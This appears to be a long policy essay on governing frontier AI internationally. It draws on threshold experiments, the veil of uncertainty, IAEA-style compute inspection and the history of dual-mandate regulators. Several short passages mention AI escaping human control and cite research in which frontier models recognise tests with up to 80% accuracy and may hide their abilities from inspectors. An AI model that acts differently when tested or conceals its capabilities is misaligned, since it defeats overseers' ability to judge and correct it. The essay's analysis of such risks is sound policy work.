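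The article recommends "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different approaches and see which work. It rejects a single global framework but doesn't dismiss cooperation altogether. Such experiments would suit risks that stay within a country and leave time to learn. They would work badly for a model that escapes human control, because one country's failed experiment could harm all the others.

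Oldenburg and Papyshev raise a related objection, that stories about AI in general narrow the range of policies people are willing to consider. They base this on a comparison of MIRI's text with DAIR's research philosophy and a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. MIRI's story, for instance, leads to central control, and Andreessen's to hardly any regulation. The study covers only one text for each outlook, so it is better evidence of how the stories work than of how much influence they have.

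Defenders of the fog image can answer that it is only shorthand for a case they can make literally. Bengio did so in Montreal when he moved from the image of a precipice to the precautionary principle. Guterres also gave a literal argument when he told the Geneva meeting that if countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, "safety travels with the technology", whereas incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one. This gives a reason for common institutions that the fog image lacks, and researchers could test it, for example by checking whether countries that share a test find more faults in a model or pay less to find them.

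The shorthand is misleading when a speaker uses it to skip steps in the argument, going directly from "nobody can see" to "the United Nations should steer". It also doesn't show which dangers deserve attention first. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the UN panel's first assessment, published in July, covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. That breadth makes it harder for one country or company to impose its own definition of risk, but governments still have to decide how much of their limited money and staff to spend on each area.

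## Does uncertainty make international cooperation easier or harder?

Uncertainty can make international cooperation easier or harder, depending on what states are uncertain about. States that can't foresee who will gain from a rule find it easier to accept a fair one. But if they don't know how much restraint would prevent a catastrophe, each has a reason to leave the restraint to others. AI involves both kinds of uncertainty, so uncertainty alone is a poor guide to whether governments will agree.

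### The veil of uncertainty

In a 1985 book on constitutions, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan explained how not knowing the future can help people agree. People quarrel over particular decisions because they know what they stand to lose. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in milk subsidies, but he might support a general rule against government interference in prices, because he can't easily work out how it would affect his income. The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for anyone to tell whether it will favour them. This is the veil of uncertainty, which Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had introduced in 1962. Brennan and Buchanan expected people behind it to prefer rules that would be tolerable whatever happened to them.

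The political scientist Oran Young, in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), applied the idea of a veil of uncertainty to bargaining between states. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he distinguished it from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people don't know their own place in society. A state behind the veil of uncertainty knows which state it is but can't predict how an arrangement will affect its interests over the years. This is a more realistic assumption about negotiators.

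Suppose two states consider a rule that whichever discovers a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI system must tell the other. In this made-up example, a state gains 10 from hearing about a flaw and loses 4 from disclosing one. A state that expects to make half the discoveries gains 3 per flaw on average, so it should accept the rule. If it expects to make more than about 71% of the discoveries, it should refuse, even though every disclosure helps the other state more than it hurts the one disclosing.

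Some AI rules fit this description. Few governments can predict whether the next escaped AI agent will come from their own companies or attack their own hospitals, so a duty to warn other countries has a good chance of being adopted. A rule for sharing access to the best models is different, because everyone knows which countries have them.

The law of the sea negotiations show that countries can reject shared rules when they know they are likely to gain most without them. Between 1973 and 1982, UN members negotiated rules for mining the deep seabed. An overwhelming majority signed, but *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons* (Bräuninger and König, 2000) notes that the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany rejected them. Nobody knew whether seabed mining would ever be profitable, but it was fairly clear whose companies would do it. Uncertainty about the size of the gains does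 little to help countries agree if they can all guess who will receive them. The same problem could arise with frontier AI.

*Magna Carta Club*, a blog post by an economics lecturer, objects more generally that most constitutional rules are about "permanently locking in existing political advantages". The UN Security Council is a good example. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), point out that Germany and Japan have never managed to reverse the 1944–45 decision to exclude them from permanent membership. Long-lasting rules make it harder for countries to predict how the rules will affect them, but they also preserve whatever the strongest countries wanted at the start.

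A state that accepts a rule without knowing how it will be affected may discover ten years later that the rule puts it at a disadvantage. Koremenos and colleagues therefore require that an institution be "incentive compatible", meaning that its members gain enough over the long run to stay, which agreement under uncertainty doesn't guarantee.

### Different kinds of ignorance

Koremenos and colleagues assume that states design institutions deliberately to solve particular problems. They compare institutions by membership, range of issues, centralisation, voting control and flexibility, and propose links between these features and three kinds of uncertainty.

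If states don't know whether others are keeping their promises, they have reason to create a central body that collects information about behaviour. If they don't know the facts, such as how dangerous a technology is, central research is useful because every member can use the findings. They should also want flexible terms, since they may learn that the original ones were wrong. And if they don't know what other states really want, they may restrict membership with entry conditions demanding enough to keep out those that aren't serious.

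One of the proposed links counts against a powerful AI agency. When the facts are uncertain, states should also want more individual control, such as a veto, because they can't foresee what a common body will decide. Uncertainty about AI would then be a reason to let an institution inform governments but not command them. Flexible terms create a further difficulty because they thin the veil of uncertainty. If members can renegotiate every two years, each can make a good guess about how it will fare until then.

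These links are conjectures, and the evidence for them varies in quality. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010) argues that researchers have relied too much on finished institutions. A treaty's flexibility may look like a sensible response to uncertainty when it was actually a concession to get one country to sign. Thompson recommends studying the bargaining itself.

For AI, it helps to ask who already has the missing knowledge.

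| What is uncertain | Who could know today | What an institution could do |
|---|---|---|
| At what capability people would lose control | Nobody | Pool research and agree on warning signs |
| Which countries will gain most by 2050 | Nobody | Very little, though this ignorance may help them agree |
| What an unreleased model can do | Its developer, in part | Require disclosure or outside tests |
| Whether a rival is secretly training a larger model | The rival | Inspect data centres |

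In the last two rows, somebody has the information and is withholding it, so more research won't reveal it. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states are reluctant to disclose information that could make them vulnerable, and a laboratory has similar reasons to hide a weakness from its competitors. Disclosure can also do harm, since the race models suggest that rivals who learn they are close together may cut corners on safety. An institution could reduce this danger by publishing what it learns about safeguards while keeping capability scores confidential.

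### The threshold experiments

Experiments on climate cooperation give the best reason to doubt that a poorly understood danger will lead states to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups of ten people play a game about avoiding a catastrophe. Each player could buy up to 20 tokens, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every token paid €0.05 to every player. If the group bought fewer than 150 tokens in total, each player lost €15. Players could propose targets and make pledges, but these were not binding.

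Without the €15 loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by letting the others contribute, although all would gain from cooperating. A cheap token costs its buyer 10 cents and earns the group 50 cents in total, of which the buyer receives only 5.

A known threshold gives each player a reason to contribute as long as the others do. Suppose each player plans to buy 15 tokens for a total of €6. A player who backs out saves at most €6 but pushes the group below 150 tokens and loses €15. Economists call this a coordination game, and its main difficulty is trusting the others to contribute.

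Barrett and Dannenberg compared four versions. Where a number was uncertain, every value in the range was equally likely.

| Version | Tokens needed | Loss per player | What groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 150 | €15 | Mostly avoided the catastrophe |
| Damage uncertain | 150 | €10 to €20 | Mostly avoided the catastrophe |
| Threshold uncertain | 100 to 200 | €15 | Failed to cooperate |
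| Both uncertain | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | Failed to cooperate |

Uncertainty about the damage made little difference because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of doing one's share. Each player was still better off contributing if the group would otherwise fall short.

Uncertainty about the threshold removed that reason. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each token after the hundredth lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5-cent payment, an expensive token was worth 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group, and cost €1. The group should therefore have bought all 200, which would have left each player €14 better off than buying none. But no individual gained by buying an expensive token, and once the group had no hope of passing 100, the cheap ones weren't worth buying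 either.

The driver on Bengio's foggy road faces this harder kind of uncertainty, since she knows that the cliff is deadly but not where it is. If she shares the brake with nine other people, each of whom loses something by braking, they may all decide that driving one more metre is unlikely to kill them.

Barrett and Dannenberg think this explains why countries agree on a collective goal for avoiding dangerous climate change and then act as if they were unaware of the danger. Something similar may have begun with AI. In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks would be severe, but didn't promise to hold back if they couldn't find it.

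Better science would help only if it narrowed the range of possible tipping points enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above it, and behaviour in the laboratory strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, an expensive token pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 tokens. Even if scientists narrowed it from 100 tokens to 40, every player would still have a reason to free-ride.

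The situation with AI is probably worse than in the game in one respect, because the players knew that every threshold from 100 to 200 was equally likely, and nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for loss of control. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports other experiments, in which uncertainty harmed cooperation most when players didn't know the probabilities. Groups in those experiments did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

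*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a 2025 paper that reviews this research, reports that people cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when they face only gradual damage. Advocates who warn of such a threshold may therefore increase caution somewhat, though perhaps not enough to prevent people from crossing it.

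### How well does the game fit AI?

The result depends on the size of the loss, although uncertainty about that size made little difference within the range Barrett and Dannenberg tested. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, each token between 100 and 200 would be worth €1.55 to its buyer, more than it costs. Players would then want to buy all 20 of their tokens if they expected the others to do the same, even without knowing the threshold. A government that believed AI might kill its entire population would be in this position, so it could not use the experiment to justify inaction.

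But governments may not believe that, as President Trump's talk of a "hoax" shows. Some officials also consider a rival's victory nearly as bad as an accident. For them, restraint also carries the danger of losing to a rival. The game doesn't include that danger, because no player wins by polluting more than the others.

Cooperation also depends on the number of players. Ten equal players in a laboratory can each regard their own contribution as minor. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of China and the United States, which each emit so much that either country's choice may decide whether the world crosses a threshold. Few states could build a dangerous frontier model, which should also make cooperation easier than in the laboratory. However, according to the same article, uncertainty about the threshold can still turn the problem back into a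 prisoner's dilemma.

Bremmer and Suleyman pointed out a more basic difference between AI and climate change. Climate change depends on total emissions, whereas one careless AI developer could endanger everyone. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) analyses a milder version, in which the smallest contributions matter most but the others also count. It finds that an institution can sometimes improve the outcome without punishing anyone, by signalling to each member what to do, as a traffic light does. This works only if each member does best by following its signal when the others follow theirs, and a developer about to overtake a rival might do better by ignoring its signal.

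The players in the experiments had no way to bind one another, so the results don't show that international institutions are useless. An agreement with penalties is most valuable in this situation. In the version with an uncertain threshold, a fine of a little over 80 cents for each expensive token a player didn't buy would have made buying worthwhile. Because uncertainty makes voluntary restraint fail, it is a reason to want an enforceable rule. States would still have to agree on the fine and have some way to verify compliance.

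### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's main response to uncertainty about AI has been to collect knowledge. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can impose fines or inspect laboratories.

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Its job is to publish a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

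The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss AI governance, with the panel's findings available to them. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, the same month the panel's first assessment appeared. Governments could compare their approaches there, but the meeting could not adopt binding rules. The next is due in New York in 2027.

This arrangement fits the theory of Koremenos and colleagues quite well. Governments don't know the facts, so they have centralised research and kept control over decisions. The arrangement fits the veil of uncertainty less well. If no government could guess whose interests the panel would serve, none should have objected, yet the country with the most powerful AI companies voted against it.

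The panel's greatest weakness is that it works from existing research. It can't make a laboratory hand over its internal test results or establish whether an army is training a model in secret, and those are the uncertainties that matter most between rivals. It can still tell a health ministry what studies have found about diagnostic systems, which is valuable to governments that can't afford to find out for themselves.

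It might still help states cooperate by persuading doubtful governments that a dangerous threshold exists, or by estimating where it lies. The experiments suggest that persuasion would soon help modestly, but that an estimate would help only once it was quite precise. That precision may be hard to reach in an annual report, because developers release several generations of models in the time it takes researchers to study one properly.

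### What could inspectors count?

Many proposals for a stronger body are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency, which also promotes nuclear power, had 178 member states in 2024, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't punish anyone itself.

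IAEA inspectors have the advantage of looking for something physical. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15 should end it with 105. If inspectors find 97, the missing 8 kilograms are roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can also count the centrifuges that enrich uranium, measure the proportions of different isotopes and look for traces of material that a state hasn't declared.

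Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that AI capabilities have no equivalent. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but can't prove that it is unable to. For example, if a model behaves safely in 300 independent trials, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Over a million uses, that still allows for almost 10,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy.

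Material accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but it can't reveal the theft of a model by copying, which leaves the original intact. A developer can also make a model more capable after an inspection by giving it better tools or training it further.

Rost adds that an inspector can measure uranium without being able to build a bomb, while an inspector of AI must be as capable as the system under inspection. This claim seems too strong, because checking is often easier than doing. A weak chess player can still see who has won a game. But the claim may well hold for a system that is trying to hide its abilities, since the inspector has to think of tricks at least as good as the system's own.

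Defenders of the nuclear model reply that an agency should measure computing power instead of capability. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training a frontier model takes huge, expensive and visible data centres full of specialised chips. Many stages of making those chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each controlled good used in nuclear programmes has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In this respect, AI should be easier to monitor than uranium.

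Belfield proposes an international agency that would check whether each country regulates its frontier developers properly. Governments would keep a register of advanced chips and audit large data centres. An auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor wouldn't have to see what the chip was computing, which should reassure companies worried about their secrets. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the best chips.

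This last condition would work like the fine in the threshold game. A state that broke the rules would be certain to lose its chip supply, whatever it believed about the distant chance of catastrophe. Nobody would need to know where the real danger began, provided that the loss of chips outweighed the gain from cheating.

The plan assumes, as Belfield says openly, that greater capability will continue to require much more computing power. It would be far less attractive if better algorithms substantially reduced that need, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 calculations to produce today, and better methods halve the requirement each year. After five years it would take about 3 × 10^24. Belfield expects the threshold for special scrutiny to rise so that it covers only the few largest projects, but it would have to fall to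 keep covering the same dangerous ability, and inspectors would then have more companies to visit every year.

By counting chips, an agency could learn that a company had carried out a very large training run, but it would still have to test the resulting model for dangerous abilities, with the difficulties Rost describes. The defenders' reply therefore works better for a rule against training above a certain size than for a rule against models with dangerous abilities.

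In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, Hatz (2025) argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Politics can also prevent cooperation. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

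China could make the same complaint about Belfield's plan, which builds on American export controls and includes a joint AI project led by the United States. The veil of uncertainty has largely lifted here, because everyone knows that America's allies make the chips. A rule about access to chips therefore looks more like a burden on China than insurance against an unknown future. An agreement might have a better chance if China helped to write the standards and kept its supply of chips as long as it met them.

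Inspectors have missed a great deal even when they had something physical to count. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the IAEA then investigated. Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme, which no inspectors were looking for because the treaty banning such weapons doesn't provide for inspections. The United States later rejected a proposal to add verification, partly to protect commercial secrets. An AI treaty could meet the same resistance, and it would need informants just as much. Protecting employees who report a secret training run would cost very little, and it would work even if nobody knows how to measure the model's capabilities.

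## What goes wrong when one message or one institution serves both aims?

A message that endorses both safety and progress can win wide support while leaving open what to do when the two conflict. An institution with a duty to serve both has to settle that conflict repeatedly. In the best-documented case, the institution usually favoured promotion, mostly because delay was a more immediate problem than an accident that might never happen. But disasters have also happened under separate safety regulators, and one agency with a joint mandate, the IAEA, has lasted since 1957.

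### A promise that nobody can break

A government that promises to make AI both safe and innovative can cite that promise to justify either allowing a model's early release or delaying it, so neither decision would show that it had broken the promise.

To see how little the promise rules out, suppose an official gives safety a weight of w and progress a weight of 1 − w. Delaying a model would add 10 units of safety and cost 6 units of progress, so the official should delay it if

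10 × w > 6 × (1 − w)

which is true when w is more than 0.375. A promise to value both aims excludes only weights of 0 and 1. An official who gives safety a weight of 5% will release the model and one who gives it 95% will delay it, and both can honestly say that they value safety and progress.

A more specific promise can fail. The regulator in Gan's model set exact limits on risk and delay, so Gan could work out when it would be impossible to meet both. Governments have a reason to avoid commitments that others can check this way.

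A statement of principle doesn't have to settle particular cases if a court can. Many constitutions protect both free speech and public order without fixing how to weigh one against the other, and courts decide the cases that arise. Defenders of the AI summit declarations can point to this precedent, but no international body has the job of deciding what the declarations require, so each government judges itself.

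### How "safety" dropped out of a G7 statement

In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) points out that the word "safety" doesn't appear in the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI and prosperity. Two years earlier, G7 governments had drawn up a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that covered cybersecurity, tests for biological threats and checks on whether models could copy themselves. In 2025 the leaders worried mainly about the strain on power grids and people missing out on the technology, and they didn't mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological weapons.

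The word count alone is weak evidence, since the leaders did call for secure and trustworthy AI. It matters more that the 2025 statement doesn't name the dangers, because readers can't tell which harms the leaders wanted to prevent.

Kraus attributes this change to the Trump administration, rivalry with China, pressure from industry and AI's growing commercial success, and notes that the G7 had mostly stressed AI's benefits in its texts of 2016 to 2018. The integrative wording probably didn't cause the change, but it made the change easy. Leaders who had praised AI's "opportunities" while recognising its "challenges" could stop mentioning most of the challenges without taking anything back.

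NATO was more open about the trade-off. In 2025 it published a summary of a plan to bring new technologies into use within 24 months. The summary accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" as part of moving quickly. Critics can challenge that decision because NATO acknowledged the risks.

A text devoted to safety might have fared no better. The United States had already refused to sign the Paris statement, and a weaker text that keeps it in the talks could be worth having if officials achieve something in them. Kraus mentions some such work that continued in 2025, including joint testing by several governments' AI institutes.

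### Can a vague agreement become a strict one?

Advocates can defend ambiguous wording by arguing that rivals can sign it and then tighten it later, as happened with agreements on the ozone layer. In 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on protecting the layer, without binding limits on the chemicals that damage it. In 1987 they agreed in Montreal to halve production of the main ones. By 1992 they had decided that rich countries would end production almost completely by 1996.

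Inspections of nuclear plants also began modestly. According to Belfield, the IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but became extensive over the following decades.

Climate change is a counterexample. Governments signed a broad convention in 1992, and worldwide carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. Fossil fuels were much harder to replace than ozone-damaging chemicals. A few companies made most of those chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and officials could count what each country produced. Governments negotiating over ozone also met regularly and were supposed to revise the limits in light of new science.

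As in the ozone case, there are few producers of frontier AI, but there is no agreed measure of danger and no safe substitute for a more capable model. The G7 texts also became less specific about risk between 2023 and 2025. A vague agreement may still be a useful start, provided it commits governments to negotiate again over something they can measure.

### When companies present growth as safety

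If capability gains count as safety gains, a company can defend its ordinary business as a public service. The safetywashing study found developers doing this with benchmarks. A looser version of this argument affected the EU's AI Act. France had proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation instead. The three governments wanted European companies to carry "our voice and values" into the global AI race.

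By then the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. Kraus thinks lobbying by Mistral and much richer companies probably helped to turn policy away from risks. A European developer might respect European values better than an American one would, which is a reason to want one, but it could still need rules.

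Critics have made a similar accusation against the Act itself. The think tank ORF Middle East reports that ethicists involved in drafting the guidelines for the Act called the Act "ethics-washing", a way to calm the public and speed up adoption. Since a safety law and the campaign to weaken it can both face this accusation, people need a way to test whether it is true.

One test of a company's sincerity about safety is whether it has done anything for safety that it wouldn't have done anyway to make money. Anthropic's six-week delay seems to pass because the company gave up time, whereas announcing that the latest model is also the safest may require no sacrifice. But the test is better at detecting sincerity than safety. The training that made InstructGPT more truthful also made it more popular, so a company might have done it for profit alone, while an expensive precaution can pass the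 test and still be useless.

### Who does the balancing?

A patient deciding whether to take a risky drug weighs benefits and risks to herself, but when a government weighs the benefits and risks of AI, they often fall on different people. If a police force buys a face-recognition system, detectives get faster searches, while the harm falls on the innocent man they arrest by mistake. An official who says only that the benefits outweigh the risks doesn't say who benefits and who is put at risk.

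For each text they study, Oldenburg and Papyshev ask who would win and who would lose. They also cite Campolo and Crawford's observation that organisations already use AI in health care, policing and finance with little democratic oversight, as if its arrival were inevitable rather than chosen. The choice to use AI may become harder to reverse, because a government that has invested heavily in it wants a return.

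The best reply is that this objection applies to far more than the integrative framing. Oldenburg and Papyshev also accuse people who fear human extinction, and who talk mostly about safety, of preferring rule by experts to wider democratic debate. Somebody has to decide under any policy, however it is worded. But people who bear a risk are in a stronger position if they can at least read the safety advice before the decision, which the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not allow.

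### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a dual mandate to encourage the commercial use of nuclear power and to protect the public from radiation. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) attribute the hurry to develop commercial nuclear power mainly to American fears of losing the lead in nuclear technology, especially to the Soviet Union. As official historians of the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, they might be expected to favour separating regulation from promotion, but they also credit the AEC with careful regulation.

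Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) believed that safety and progress went together, because they knew one bad accident could set the industry back for years. They also worried about excessive rules. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, warned that "unnecessary regulation" might end nuclear power before it got started. People who now call safety and AI progress complementary hold a similar view.

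The AEC's first serious test came in January 1956, when a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony.

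The commissioners granted the permit in August by three votes to one, on condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor. One of the majority said that they wouldn't ordinarily do this, but that waiting might delay an important programme. The AEC refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan, where the companies planned to build the reactor. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident suggests that the advisers had good reason to want more experiments first, though one accident can't prove that the permit was a mistake.

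According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC considered growth more urgent than safety, though not more important, and the effect was much the same. To use invented numbers, if a reactor of doubtful safety had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a commissioner who served for five years would have about a 0.5% chance of having to explain the accident, but would almost certainly have to explain a delay. Members of Congress added to the pressure by threatening to make the AEC build reactors itself if private companies were too slow.

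In 1957 Congress passed an insurance law that served both of the AEC's aims. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million of damage per reactor, and the government added $500 million. The extra cover protected accident victims, but Walker and Wellock describe the motive as largely promotional, because companies were reluctant to go ahead without it. The law also made the safety advisers' reports public and required public hearings on reactor applications. Congressional staff had considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for a body that only regulated.

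The AEC's duties to promote and regulate nuclear power continued to conflict. In 1971, after tests raised doubts about the emergency cooling of reactors, the AEC rushed out temporary rules, hoping to avoid licensing delays. The hearings that followed took 135 days and revealed that the agency's own experts disagreed about the rules. The AEC also proposed cutting the permitted radioactive releases from power plants by a factor of about 100, but by then its reputation as a promoter led many critics to doubt that it would enforce the new limits.

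Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon wanted a new agency for a different reason, to license plants faster during the energy crisis of 1973–74. Congress split the AEC in 1974. Its two successors began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the other agency took over energy research and development.

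Separation gave the safety regulators the final say and one less reason to ignore warnings, but they still missed some. In 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar faults had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

### Aircraft, oil and Fukushima

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* describes how critics attacked this arrangement after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996. A fire in the cargo hold brought the aircraft down and killed all 110 people on board. Accident investigators had urged the FAA in 1988 to require smoke detectors and fire-suppression equipment in such holds, but the FAA had decided that the benefits didn't justify the cost.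 A regulator without a promotional duty might have made the same decision.

Congress dropped the FAA's duty to promote aviation that October, in a section of *104th Congress Public Law 264* headed "Elimination of dual mandate". But the legislators who negotiated the final text said they meant only to address any public perception of a conflict, not to change the agency's organisation or functions.

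In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, who knew the aircraft best. An AI regulator that relied on a laboratory's own tests would be in a similar position, whatever its legal mandate.

The Minerals Management Service leased areas of seabed to American oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and also regulated the safety of their rigs. It therefore stood to lose revenue if it slowed drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and the following month the interior secretary ordered the agency's break-up. An independent commission later found that the agency had a dangerous conflict of interest. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by an environmental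 campaign group, attributes the break-up to that commission, but the order came months before the commission reported.

The government has now reunited the leasing and safety bureaus. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced in April that it would merge them to improve coordination, and promised to keep all existing safety standards. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the secretary signed the order in July. Having two agencies oversee one oil rig probably does create extra work. But *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that the merged agency has fewer staff and may face budget cuts while its responsibilities grow. If its safety record gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the cuts caused the decline.

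Japan's nuclear regulator was formally a separate agency, but it belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded that the regulator and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total power failure. The regulator hadn't made the owner prepare for such a failure. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with a more independent body and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

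These cases are famous largely because something went wrong, so they can't show how often joint mandates fail. In his 2017 book *Structured to Fail?*, Christopher Carrigan, who studies public administration, compared the performance ratings of American federal agencies. Regulators that also had other kinds of duties scored lower on average. But he doubted that the offshore agency's mixture of duties explained Deepwater Horizon, and he argued that combining duties can be worthwhile when they need close coordination.

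### Why the IAEA is different

Advocates of a joint mandate for AI usually cite the IAEA. Belfield quotes its founding statute, which requires the agency to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The agency must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes.

The promotional duty has given many governments more reason to join and accept inspection. A government without nuclear weapons can get help with cancer treatment, farming or electricity, and in return it lets inspectors check that it isn't making a bomb.

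The IAEA also avoids the AEC's main difficulty of wanting companies to build the same reactors whose safety it had to judge. IAEA inspectors look for nuclear material that a country has diverted to weapons, and a country can run its power stations without diverting any. National regulators, rather than the IAEA, license the power stations. The agency's inspectors also work in a different department from the staff who provide technical help.

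Even so, the IAEA's promotion of nuclear energy may have spread some of the danger its inspectors are there to prevent. In a 2014 study, the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them make or process nuclear fuel. Some of these countries may have asked for the help because they already wanted weapons. Belfield considers the agency a success overall, citing assessments that it has done remarkably well at agreeing safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations.

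Taken together, the cases suggest four conditions that make a joint mandate safer:

- The body promotes one thing and guards against another, so a bad safety finding doesn't defeat its own project.
- The people responsible for promotion can't overrule the safety staff or control their careers.
- People who would bear the risk can see the safety advice before the decision.
- A country or company gets help only if it accepts inspection.

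In 1956, the AEC met none of these conditions. The IAEA meets most of them, although it keeps its detailed inspection findings confidential. With so few cases, the list is only a reasonable guess at what matters.

Like the IAEA, the international AI agency Belfield wants would have two duties: to spread the benefits of frontier models and to make sure developers build them safely. But the benefit and the danger may come from the same model. The IAEA can supply power-station fuel that is too weak for a bomb, but nobody knows how to supply a frontier model's skill at fixing software without its skill at attacking it. An AI agency could follow the IAEA more closely by promoting particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, and leaving others to develop frontier models.

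### Four institutions or one?

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the work among four possible institutions.

| Institution | Main work | Existing models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on benefits and risks | UN climate panel | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | Civil aviation and nuclear agencies | Keeping up with AI and getting states to join |
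| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Research how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse | CERN and the ITER fusion project | Getting access to models, and drawing safety researchers away from developers |

This arrangement separates the body that would develop AI from the one that would set its safety standards. Ho and colleagues grouped tasks that fit well together and that existing organisations already combine. Avoiding conflicts of interest was not their main reason, and they accept that one institution could take on several of the roles.

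The record of dual mandates suggests that some combinations would be safer than others. The commission and the safety project would combine well, since neither would depend on the success of a particular model. Ho and colleagues expect the collaborative to do safety research too, and think it could grow into a leading safety project. That research would be useful, but if the collaborative also set the standards, it would be judging its own model, probably while its members were waiting to use it.

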